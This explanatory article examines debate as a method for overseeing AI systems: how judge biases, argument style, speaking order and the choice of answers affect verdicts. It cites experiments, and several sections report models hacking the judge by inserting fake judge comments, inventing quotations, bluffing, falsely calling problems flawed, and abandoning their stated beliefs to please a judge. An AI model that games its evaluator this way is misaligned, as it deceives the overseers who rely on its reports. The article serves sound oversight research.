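Transparent could warn guests about Hilton's extras. But a guest who believes the warning can still book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a cell phone and taking taxis instead of renting a car. If the inconvenience is equivalent to paying $10, the stay costs the guest $90 in all, still less than Transparent's $100. Hilton now loses $20 on the guest, and Transparent has gained no customer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Educating customers makes them less profitable, so no firm wants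 to do it.

They suggest that printers are sold in a similar way. Manufacturers advertise a low price for the printer and earn their money on ink. Only 3 percent of printer owners in one report said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

The outcome depends on the share of customers who are naive, because their spending on extras pays for the cheap rooms. If 60 percent of guests are naive, extras bring in an average of $12 per guest, and Hilton can charge $88 for the room. An informed guest pays $98, including the inconvenience of avoiding the extras, and still prefers Hilton. If only 40 percent are naive, the room costs $92 and the informed guest's total rises to $102, so Transparent's offer is better and its warning can attract customers. The threshold in this example is 50 percent, and in general it is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price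 a firm can charge for them. Gabaix and Laibson found an equilibrium in which firms hide the price of extras when the share of naive customers is above the threshold, and one in which they reveal it when the share is below.

The mechanism only partly applies to debate, because the hotels' profits are not zero-sum. Of the $20 that Hilton loses on an educated guest, the guest keeps $10, the inconvenience uses up the other $10, and Transparent gets nothing. In a zero-sum debate, Bob gains whatever Alice loses. If a prize went to the hotel with the larger profit, Transparent would pay for the advertisement, because reducing Hilton's profit would help it win. The hotel example therefore gives no reason to expect a debater to stay silent when their rival benefits from a one-sided trick or from the judge's leaning.

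The comparison fits shared biases better, because a debater also gains nothing by educating the judge about them. But a debater has less reason to stay silent than a hotel that depends on naive guests. The hotel would lose the income from their mistakes, while Bob would lose only the words he uses for the warning. If the warning took no words away from his argument, Bob would be indifferent, and a small reward for accurate warnings could be enough to make him give one. The debaters would be in the hotels' position if the judge rated each of them separately and training rewarded a high rating. A warning about jargon could then lower both ratings, so both debaters would do better to keep quiet.

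## Whether style biases cancel when both debaters can use them

A style bias that both debaters can use may favor neither answer and still make the judge less accurate. For example, if Alice and Bob can both impress the judge with irrelevant figures, the figures may give neither Alaska nor Bali an advantage, but the judge may still pick the better destination less often than before.

### A level verdict can still be inaccurate

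Suppose the evidence favors Bali by 1 on the logistic scale used earlier. A judge who considers only the evidence picks Bali 73 percent of the time. Now both debaters pad their arguments with exchange rates. The padding helps them equally, but the judge has to pick the evidence out of it and gives the evidence only 0.4 of its former weight. Bali's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and the judge picks Bali 60 percent of the time. The same would happen to Alaska if the evidence favored Alaska, so the padding favors neither destination, but it causes 13 more mistakes in every 100 debates.

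Padding weakens the training signal more than it lowers the judge's accuracy. Without padding, a debater wins 73 percent of the time with the better answer and 27 percent with the worse one, a difference of 46 points. With padding, it wins 60 and 40 percent of the time, a difference of 20 points, so the reward for having the better answer falls by more than half. A majority vote among nine judges who are each right 60 percent of the time would bring accuracy back to 73 percent, but only if the judges made their mistakes independently.

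When a bias that both debaters exploit makes the judge give evidence less weight, a debater with clearly better evidence has a reason to flag it. Here the padding hurts Bob, who has the better evidence. If a warning restored half of the lost weight, the score in Bob's favor would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The words the warning uses would lower it by 0.2, to 0.5, so Bob's chance of winning would rise from 60 to 62 percent. Alice, whose case is weaker, would rather keep the padding. With these numbers, the warning helps Bob only if the evidence at full weight favors Bob by more than two thirds of a point.

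Some real biases probably cancel, at least in the sense that they don't tilt the verdict toward either debater. For example, AI judges tend to prefer text written by their own model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that this is not a problem in self-play, because the same model writes both sides.

Their experiments also show what looks like dilution. Two AI debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. Each round gave both debaters the same number of additional words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy held steady over more rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo it fell significantly after the second round. Khan and colleagues suspect that the weaker judge could not deliberate well over a longer exchange. These models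 are now several generations old, and current models may judge long debates more accurately.

### Training a solution-writer against a critic

Neither example shows what happens when debaters learn to exploit a particular judge. Kenton and colleagues studied this in 2026 by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged and could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which was meant to imitate a future in which each generation of AI systems judges the next.

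The researchers trained one model to both write solutions and critique them. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they rewarded the model directly for matching them. In another comparison, they trained a solution-writer on the judge's verdicts without a critic.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
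| Judge's verdict after debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap, gaining 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that the accuracy lasted. Without a critic, the solution-writer's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. With a critic, accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there. Developers would not know when to stop training on a task with no answer key, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

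The judge also kept its ability to tell right from wrong for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge about 0. A judge that approves almost everything gets a low score, even if its accuracy is high because most solutions are correct. Without a critic, the coefficient declined steadily. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

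The evidence is limited to four debate runs, three runs without a critic, and one run with known answers. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch taught the model to write solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay judge hacking, so the critic may not explain all of the delay. The long plateau suggests that it explains some, because by then the solution-writer had apparently stopped improving and still had not started fooling the judge.

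This success doesn't look like two equal styles canceling out. Without a critic, the solution-writer learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed and insert fake comments from the judge. The critic didn't respond in the same way. Its more effective critiques pointed to skipped steps and unsupported claims, which the judge could check. In debate, the solution-writer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but the fake comments disappeared. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which habits debate prevents, or why.

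They also tried a more even contest of style. Instead of adding a critic, they showed the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded the one the judge preferred. Neither solution had an advantage in skill or role, yet the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This test was preliminary, but the result makes sense. A solution can win by being slightly more impressive than the other, so training keeps rewarding small increases in style even though the two solutions win equally often on average. Equal access to a bias can therefore lead both sides to exploit it more, and criticism seems to be what helped in debate.

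### Why the preference for length did not cancel

In the runs without word limits, both sides could exploit the judge's preference for length, yet the critic won almost every debate. In a post about the results, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic reads the solution first and can adapt its attack, while the solution-writer has to prepare for any attack. In the main version of the game, the solution-writer also could not reply.

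Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. But a judge who favors the critic does not always ruin training. In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solution-writer and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. Their critics learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emphatic language whether or not the solutions contained an error. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and denounce it in the second, when the solution-writer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions still became more accurate.

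The likely reason is that training compared several solutions to the same problem with one another, so rhetoric that lowers all their scores equally leaves the better ones ahead. Suppose a correct solution scores 1 on the logistic scale and a wrong one scores −1, and the critic's rhetoric lowers both scores by 2. Correct solutions then win 27 percent of the time and wrong ones 5 percent, a difference of 22 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 20 points left in the padded debate about Bali, where the verdict favored neither side. A judge biased toward one side can therefore be better for training than an even-handed judge who hardly responds to evidence, as long as the biased judge still does.

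But if the critic's rhetoric is too effective, it leaves little to learn from. If it takes off 4 points, correct solutions win 5 percent of the time and wrong ones 1 percent. The collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs may have happened this way, since correct solutions earn hardly more reward than wrong ones when the critic wins almost everything.

Wells and colleagues saw judge hacking get worse during training, while Kenton and colleagues, who used word limits, saw the judge remain reliable. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems to explain the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to handicap it by restricting how long it could reason. In both experiments, the critic gained only when the judge turned against the solution, and it learned to object to correct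 solutions.

Word limits prevented the collapse, but the critic turned to other ways of impressing the judge. With a limit of 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although accuracy remained stable. The judge's instructions already told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but this general warning evidently did not make the judge immune to these tactics.

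The limits can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw, so Kenton and colleagues would like a less restrictive rule. They think that, with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

The critic's dishonesty does not trouble them much, because after training they would keep only the solution-writer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They consider this arrangement cautious because a critic with an unfair advantage forces the solution-writer to be overwhelmingly convincing from the start. But an answer that convinces the judge may still be false, and they concede that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence.

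In another of their experiments, the two debaters came closer to using the same style. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the solution-writer had misread the question, and put its accusations in capital letters. The judge often believed it. When the researchers allowed a rebuttal, the solution-writer responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

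When a rebuttal let both sides shout, the weaker judge did better and focused more on the mathematics. Debates with it also trained solution-writers almost as accurate as those from debates with the stronger judge. If shouting by both sides merely obscured the evidence, the judge should have done worse. However, the rebuttal also let the solution-writer correct false claims about what it had written, which may explain the whole improvement. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

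### What the detective debates leave untested

People may react differently from AI judges. Liu and colleagues found that style can sway human judges in debates about detective stories, but they did not directly test whether shared styles cancel, because no debate had both sides using a rhetorical device. They built 68 debates from four stories. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a device. These 16 covered four devices, each given to either side in two versions. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the real culprit.

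The average shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the device comes from all four devices together.

| Device | Shift toward the side using it | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The estimated effects are all in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone. Only 72 to 76 people judged each device, too few to establish an effect of this size. The devices also did not detectably differ in strength. The experiment therefore supports a claim about these styles as a group, but does not establish whether any single one, such as jargon, influences judges at all.

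The opponent's turns stayed the same, so the 8.6 points measure what a debater gains when only that debater uses a device. They are not evidence that the advantage would survive if both sides used the device, or that a warning would fail. A test of cancellation would need debates in which both sides used jargon, and it would need to measure accuracy as well as which side won.

It would also need judges who do better than chance when the debaters don't use jargon. The published figures imply that judges named the right culprit about 51 percent of the time in the ordinary debates and about 52 percent in the manipulated ones, which is hardly better than chance with two suspects. The evidence had so little influence on these judges that padding could hardly reduce it, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the devices are harmless.

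Participants were poor at noticing bias. After the verdict, 55 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49 percent of those who had read an ordinary one. Thirty percent named the right side, only slightly more than the roughly 28 percent expected if everyone who reported bias had picked a side at random. Only 11 percent identified the device. Those who said they were familiar with the device in their debate followed it just as often as those who did not.

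The judges who named the right side followed the device less often than the other judges did, but they were barely more accurate. They found the real culprit 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the others. The device helped the truthful side about as often as the other side, so a judge who resisted it lost about as many correct verdicts as mistaken ones. To be more accurate, the judge would also have had to read the evidence better.

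### Speaking order and its remedies

When debaters take turns, only one of them can speak last, so a judge's bias toward the last speaker cannot cancel within a single debate, however skilled the debaters are. It can cancel over a series of debates in which each answer's debater speaks last equally often.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges often preferred the answer in a particular position, choosing A over B even after the researchers swapped the answers. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98 percent confident in a verdict that it reversed after the swap. Human judges showed little position bias in these debates. To keep the AI judges' bias from favoring one debater, the researchers had the judge decide each debate twice, once in each order. They also had both debaters write at the same time in every round, so that neither could read the other's argument for that round before writing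 their own.

Simultaneous writing makes it easier to swap the debaters' places, because researchers can rearrange the same transcript and it will still make sense. If Bob spoke second and replied to Alice's latest point, putting his reply first would make the exchange incoherent, so researchers have to run a new debate with the places reversed. Irving and colleagues also considered simultaneous turns when they proposed debate. But when one debater criticizes the other's solution, the critic has to see the solution first, so only later turns, such as closing statements, can be simultaneous.

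Swapping the order of the answers stops a preference for the first position from favoring either answer overall, but it doesn't necessarily make the verdicts accurate. Suppose the evidence favors the right answer by 1 on the logistic scale and the judge favors whichever answer comes first by 3. The judge is right 98 percent of the time when the right answer comes first and 12 percent when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, compared with 73 percent for a judge with no position preference. With a weaker preference of 0.8, the average is about 70 percent.

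The detective debates may contain an order effect of this kind, but it is hard to isolate because Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story. In debates without any rhetorical device, judges were right 75 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32 percent when that debater spoke second. The truthful debater went first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their reasoning, 72 and 66 percent solved the first pair of stories, while 51 and 29 percent solved the second pair. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking first from the difficulty of the mysteries.

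### When a style suits false answers better

Self-play makes the debaters equally skilled, and swapping their positions balances any advantage from position, but they still defend different answers. If a way of arguing works better for false answers than for true ones, it will favor the debater defending the false answer even when both can use it.

Skill is the easier of these to control, though even identical limits don't guarantee that both debaters use a bias equally. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the AI judge rated the debaters with longer arguments higher. Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded its target by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to it, so Claude 2.1 would have gained from the judge's preference for length in a match between them. Khan and colleagues therefore rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Because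 both debaters had the same role, this limit restricted them equally, whereas a limit on the critic alone restricts only one side.

They also found a style that seemed to suit false answers. Their debaters could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. In one test, debaters could present only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Both debaters could argue freely, but doing so helped the one defending the wrong answer more. The story usually contains passages that support the true answer, while the case for a false answer depends more on a plausible account of what those passages mean, which fluent prose helps to supply. A judge biased toward fluent prose would therefore lean toward false answers in such a debate, even though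 both debaters could use that style.

A preference for genuine quotations has the opposite effect. It is also a preference about how debaters argue, but the debater with the true answer can satisfy it more easily. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. This widened the advantage of defending the right answer, perhaps partly because stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. AI judges reached 76 percent accuracy and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. In consultancy, where nobody argued back, the same kind of selection made AI judges less accurate.

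So competition to please a judge can improve verdicts, at least where the judge can check what the debaters present. This result has two limits. First, choosing the best of several arguments optimizes for the judge's approval less strongly than training does, and the strict word limits had already ruled out the easiest trick. Second, the debaters were models trained to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had to rewrite their prompts and choose plausible wrong answers to keep such debates going. Some of the truth's advantage may therefore have come from the debaters' honesty training, and further training that rewarded only winning could weaken its effect.

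## Who objects when debaters choose their own answers

When two debaters must defend different answers, a judge's bias toward one answer gives the debater defending the other a reason to object. If debaters choose their own answers, the disadvantaged debater can switch to the favored answer instead. Once both defend that answer, neither has a reason to mention the bias.

### Why the original design lets debaters agree

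Irving and colleagues chose not to make one debater mislead the judge, because developers cannot say in advance what would count as misleading and because they would be training a system to deceive. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would instead compete to tell the truth convincingly.

Free choice also turns the game into a search for the best answer. If Alice answers Alaska and Bob knows a better destination, Bob can name it and win, so Alice is safe only if she names the best destination. If the answers were assigned, the experimenter would have to think of that destination first. A debater can also answer that the question is too hard to settle. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward such an answer if the debater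 can justify it, but they warn that debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins.

In their own experiments, they still had one debater tell the truth and the other lie. They reasoned that if an honest debater beats every liar, a debater trained to win will choose honesty when it has the choice. But by the same reasoning, if the judge leans toward a wrong answer enough for it to beat the truth more than half the time, a debater trained to win will choose that answer.

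### Why both debaters may settle on the judge's favorite

The vacation model shows how strong a warning has to be to prevent this. As before, the evidence favors Bali by 1 (*e* = −1), the judge leans toward Alaska by 2 (*b* = 2), and flagging the leaning costs 0.2 (*c* = 0.2). If Alice and Bob both defend Alaska equally well, each wins half the time. Now suppose Bob switches to Bali and flags the leaning, which removes a fraction *f* of it. The score in Alice's favor becomes

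−1 + 2(1 − *f*) + 0.2

If the flag removes a quarter of the leaning, the score is 0.7 and Bob wins 33 percent of the time, so switching is a mistake. If it removes three quarters, the score is −0.3 and Bob wins 57 percent of the time. The two choices are equally good when *f* is 0.6.

The following table gives Alice's chance of winning if flagging the judge's leaning reduces it by a quarter. A debater who defends Bali against Alaska flags the leaning, and nobody flags it when both debaters defend the same answer.

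| | Bob defends Alaska | Bob defends Bali |
|---|---|---|
| Alice defends Alaska | 50% | 67% |
| Alice defends Bali | 33% | 50% |

Alice raises her chance of winning by 17 percentage points if she chooses Alaska over Bali, whichever answer Bob defends, and the same is true for Bob. If both start out defending Bali, they will not both keep defending it, because either one can win two debates out of three by switching to Alaska.

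When answers were assigned, a warning was worth giving even if it removed only a tenth of the judge's leaning, because Bob's alternative was to defend Bali without one and win 27 percent of the time. When debaters choose their answers, Bob can instead defend Alaska and win 50 percent of the time, so a warning that weak no longer justifies giving up the favored answer.

In general, a debater does better with the true answer, flag included, only if

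*b*(1 − *f*) + *c* < |*e*|

For the truth to win after a debater flags the judge's leaning, the leaning that remains plus whatever the debater loses by flagging it must be smaller than the truth's advantage in evidence. If the leaning is weaker than the evidence to begin with, the truth wins most debates without a flag, so the leaning does no lasting damage. With evidence of strength 1, the truth can overcome a leaning of up to 1 without a flag. A flag that removes a quarter of the leaning raises this limit only to about 1.07, while one that removes three quarters raises it to 3.2.

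Debaters who agree on Alaska can still criticize each other. If Alice falsely says that a ferry runs all winter, Bob can point this out, and he might win the debate under the rule that punishes misleading statements. But he wouldn't gain by warning about the judge's bias, because the bias isn't a statement Alice made and the warning would weaken both cases equally.

The trained system can skip the debate and give only its opening answer, so its advice reflects the judge's bias. It recommends Alaska without any sign that the judge had a preference.

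### Whether debaters choose what the judge wants to hear

The calculation assumes that debaters can tell which way the judge leans and will give up a better answer to exploit it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether language models do this when they know something about the judge. They collected 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times. They treated a model's most common response as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's stance stayed the same.

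Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and asked it to choose a stance to defend. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. For comparison, they also had the models choose a stance with no description of the judge.

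The models often abandoned their beliefs after reading the description but rarely did so otherwise. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Carro and colleagues had expected models to adapt to the judge more when facing an opponent. The two GPT models did, but Claude and Gemini changed sides more often in consultancy. An opponent is therefore not needed for models to try to please the judge, and in two of the four models, having one may have reduced this tendency.

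This supports the assumption that debaters will follow a leaning they know about, but it doesn't show that following it wins, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and never took on the personality in the description. The two debaters also couldn't settle on the same answer, because the researchers gave the opponent whichever stance the first debater had rejected. The researchers didn't train the debaters, which changed sides because a prompt told them to win and described the judge. A debater in training would have to infer the leaning from the verdicts. The questions had no correct answers, so a model that changed its stance had not necessarily moved away from the truth. Carro and colleagues also call their measure of belief relatively weak.

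They also found that the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This might seem reassuring, because if arguing against its beliefs handicaps a debater enough, it will do better to keep its own answer even before a judge who leans the other way.

However, the handicap may have come from the judge. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models defending each side, and on average about 20 of the 24 went to the same side. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, as language models may well do, it would have leaned toward debaters who argued for those beliefs. The debaters don't seem to have argued worse against their beliefs, since a second AI judge that compared single arguments found those arguments clearer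 and more relevant. The verdicts may also have been consistent because some stances are easier to defend, such as the stance that a personal trainer should not invent certifications.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues give more direct evidence that AI judges lean toward certain answers in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments on matters of opinion, harmful topics and misinformation, and asked models to rate how persuasive they were. Models rated a bare assertion that matched the beliefs they had acquired in training above a well-made argument against those beliefs, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A debater that chooses its own answer could therefore gain an advantage by picking the one such a judge already believes. This does no harm where the judge's beliefs are true, as they probably are on many questions of misinformation, but developers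 would use debate mainly for questions where they can't count on the judge's beliefs being true.

### When only one debater chooses

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 open debates, one debater, the protagonist, defended the model's own answer and the other had to object. The researchers reused debates with assigned answers and picked out the protagonists. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right on 88 percent of questions about a source text that the judge could not see, 84 percent of text questions without such a source, and 71 percent of questions with images.

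Judges were much better at noticing when the protagonist was wrong than they were in open consultancy, where nobody objected. They did somewhat worse than in consultancy when the protagonist was right, presumably because the opponent sometimes talked them out of the correct answer. Having an opponent made training less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes, which may well be worth losing some correct verdicts, since a model learns bad habits when its mistakes are rewarded.

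The protagonist did not choose its answer with a judge in mind, so the experiment could not show a debater abandoning the truth to please a judge. But it does show that an opponent who must always object will often have to defend a falsehood, because each question had one right and one wrong option and the protagonist was right most of the time.

Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the critic agree with the proposed answer. The critic then erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, and it seldom invented objections to correct ones. Approving a wrong solution can still mislead the judge, because judges tend to follow the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same research, reports the judges' recall, which is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly. For the smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, recall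 was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably due to question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on harder questions.

They also describe a reward they hope to use in training. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if their answer is wrong. This discourages them from agreeing on a mistake as long as somebody can recognize it. But on a question without an answer key, only the judge can decide whether they are wrong. A judge who leans toward Alaska would penalize two systems that agree on Bali but not two that agree on Alaska. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried and dropped a version with two proposers, each judged only on the quality of its final answer, because neither proposer had a reason to engage with the other.

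### The difficulty of keeping two answers apart

Identical answers are also a problem when the judge has no leaning. Critics of the original design point out that they provide little training signal. If both debaters say Alaska, each wins about half the time whether or not Alaska is right, so they can't learn from the verdicts which answer to give. In self-play, the model may give the same answer twice from the start of training, so agreement is poor evidence that training has found a good answer.

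Defenders replied that developers could discard identical answers and draw new ones. If developers move on to another question, the debaters learn nothing about the questions they agree on. Staying with the same question may require drawing a great many answers. Most alternatives to the usual answer will be worse, and early in training a debater may be unable to defend the right one even when it is drawn. Training may then remove the variation in answers that the method depends on. Defenders therefore suggested giving debaters a bonus for different answers and gradually withdrawing it.

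In the vacation model, such a bonus postpones the problem. While it lasts, it may give Bob a reason to defend Bali and learn how to warn the judge. When developers withdraw it, Bob will return to Alaska unless the warning has become strong enough to remove 60 percent of the leaning. Defenders also argued that a draw is not the best possible result, so a debater still has a reason to look for an answer that wins more often. This argument holds if the judge follows the evidence, but if the judge has a strong leaning, Bob will find that Bali wins less than half the time, however often he tries it.

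Another solution is to let one debater answer first and make the other give a different answer. But if the first debater usually picks the right answer, the second usually has to pick a wrong one, and a judge who knows this can favor the first without weighing the arguments. For example, suppose a judge cannot add up a long list of numbers. The first debater says the total is 92. The second says 91 and gives a total for each half of the list, so that the first can attack whichever is wrong. The first can refuse to break down its own total and remind the judge that whoever answers first is usually right. The rule therefore creates a role bias that can let the first debater win even when its answer is false.

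Hiding which debater answered first would keep the judge from using this shortcut, unless the debaters can reveal it. One debater might argue that its rival's answer looks invented to differ from its own. If the debaters can inspect each other's internal computations, one may be able to prove that it was. A more elaborate proposal has two systems choose the answers and two others argue for them. The arguing systems don't know which chooser had to propose a good answer and which had to oppose it, so they can't tell the judge.

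The debaters could also defend claims about different subjects instead of answering the same question. Each would criticize the other's claim, and the judge would decide which side did better overall. Every claim then has a critic, and neither debater has to take the wrong side merely because its opponent took the right one. The judge still has to compare, for example, an argument about irrigation with one about vacations, and a claim the judge already believes starts with an advantage. But only one side has this advantage, so the other has a reason to attack it.

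### What a guaranteed objector costs

The simplest way to make the debaters defend different answers is to assign them opposed ones. The judge cannot infer from the rules which answer is right, and a judge bias toward either answer hurts the debater defending the other, who can object. But with the numbers used here, guaranteeing that one debater has reason to object is not enough by itself to make the right answer win.

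| Who decides the answers | Share of the leaning a flag must remove before anyone gives it | Share it must remove before Bali wins most debates against Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 10% | 60% |
| The debaters | 60% | 60% |

Assigning answers helps when the warning removes between 10 and 60 percent of the leaning. When Bob is assigned to Bali, training rewards every improvement in the warning, so Bob may eventually learn to remove more than 60 percent. If the debaters choose their answers, even a warning that removes half of the leaning wins only 45 percent of debates, less than the 50 percent Bob could win by defending Alaska. Training would therefore steer Bob away from Bali before the warning could improve.

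This advantage disappears if no warning can remove that much of the judge's leaning, or if Alice learns to strengthen that leaning just as quickly. A good test would be to train debaters under both rules with the same biased judge.

Assigning debaters opposing answers means that one of them has to defend a falsehood. When one model plays both sides, it spends half of its practice arguing for the worse answer and is rewarded whenever it succeeds. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of training. But letting debaters choose their answers doesn't avoid it either when the judge leans strongly the wrong way, because the rewards then lead both debaters to defend the worse answer, Alaska.

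Assigning answers also requires someone to supply the candidate answers. On many complicated questions, the best answer is that it depends or that the question rests on a mistake, so two debaters assigned yes and no may spend their time arguing over what the question means.

Assigning a debater an answer also doesn't ensure that it will really oppose its rival. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would exploit ambiguous wording and drift toward the same position in different words. They therefore required each debater to argue consistently from a general stance that fit its assigned statement.

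With a critic whose only job is to attack, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, there is no need for a list of candidate answers. The solution-writer can give any answer, and the critic gains by pointing out a judge's bias toward it. But the critic also has to attack correct answers, and the solution-writer will still prefer the answer the judge favors unless the critic can overcome that bias. Their experiments on mathematics did not test this, since the weaknesses they found in the judge concerned how the systems argued, not which answer they gave.

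When developers suspect that the judge favors one answer, an assigned opponent or a dedicated critic therefore looks safer than letting both debaters choose their answers, even though it will sometimes argue for something false. How much safer depends on whether the debater arguing against the judge's bias can change the judge's mind, as assigned debaters sometimes did with the human judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

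## Whether the disadvantaged debater can move a judge who already leans one way

Irving and colleagues doubted from the start that every judge would give up a bias. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The judge may keep believing it however well Bob argues against it, and better incentives would not help because Bob is already trying to win.

One possible cause is belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument that roses must be flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers, since cats need water too. People miss the flaw because they already agree with the conclusion. In a debate, this bias helps the debater who defends what the judge believes. If that is Alice, the judge accepts her weak arguments without much inspection but looks for flaws in Bob's strong ones.

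### Three kinds of leaning

A judge who favors Alaska before the debate may have a reasonable prior, meaning a starting belief that fits what the judge knows. If most of the judge's friends have tried both places and preferred Alaska, it makes sense to favor it, and a debate that erased this belief would make the verdict worse. A second judge may have a mistaken prior, perhaps from an unreliable travel article, but still weigh new evidence properly. A third may habitually discount evidence against Alaska. Enough evidence will correct the second judge's prior, but it may never overcome the third judge's habit.

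Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple way to represent a mistaken prior. Their judge starts with the wrong probabilities but updates them correctly whenever a debater reveals a fact. They left the analysis of this judge to later work, but their formula for independent pieces of evidence shows what to expect:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + arguments for the answer − arguments against it

The vacation model uses log-odds, the logistic scale on which 0 means 50 percent and 2 means 88 percent. An argument's strength is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the fact it reports would be if the argument's side were right than if it were wrong. For example, an argument reporting a fact that is 3.3 times as likely if Bali is the better destination has a strength of 1.2.

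Suppose Bob's four best arguments for Bali have strengths of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and Alice's four best for Alaska have strengths of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each debater presents one argument per round, strongest first. The table shows how confident three judges are that Alaska is the better destination.

| Judge | Before the debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
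| Has no leaning | 50% | 35% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| Leans toward Alaska but weighs evidence fairly | 88% | 80% | 69% | 52% | 35% |
| Leans toward Alaska and gives Bob's arguments a third of their weight | 88% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

The judge who weighs evidence fairly switches to Bali only in the fourth round, so a shorter debate would have ended with the wrong verdict. The judge who discounts Bob's arguments finishes exactly as confident in Alaska as before the debate. In every later round, Bob would need an argument more than three times as strong as Alice's to make any progress.

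A debater who starts ahead also has a reason to waste time. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that sound serious and take a whole round to answer. If Alice spends two of the four rounds on such objections and Bob spends them replying, each has time for only two real arguments, and the fair-minded judge ends at 69 percent for Alaska.

When debaters present their strongest arguments first, it can become clear early that one of them has lost. Alice is ahead by 2.2 after the first round, and Bob's three remaining arguments can add at most 1.2, because his best one moved the discounting judge by only 0.4. A researcher who asked the judge for a probability after each argument could see this. But the probabilities would look the same if Bob had a weak case, so the researcher would also need to know how strong the arguments were.

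### People with opinions about COVID-19

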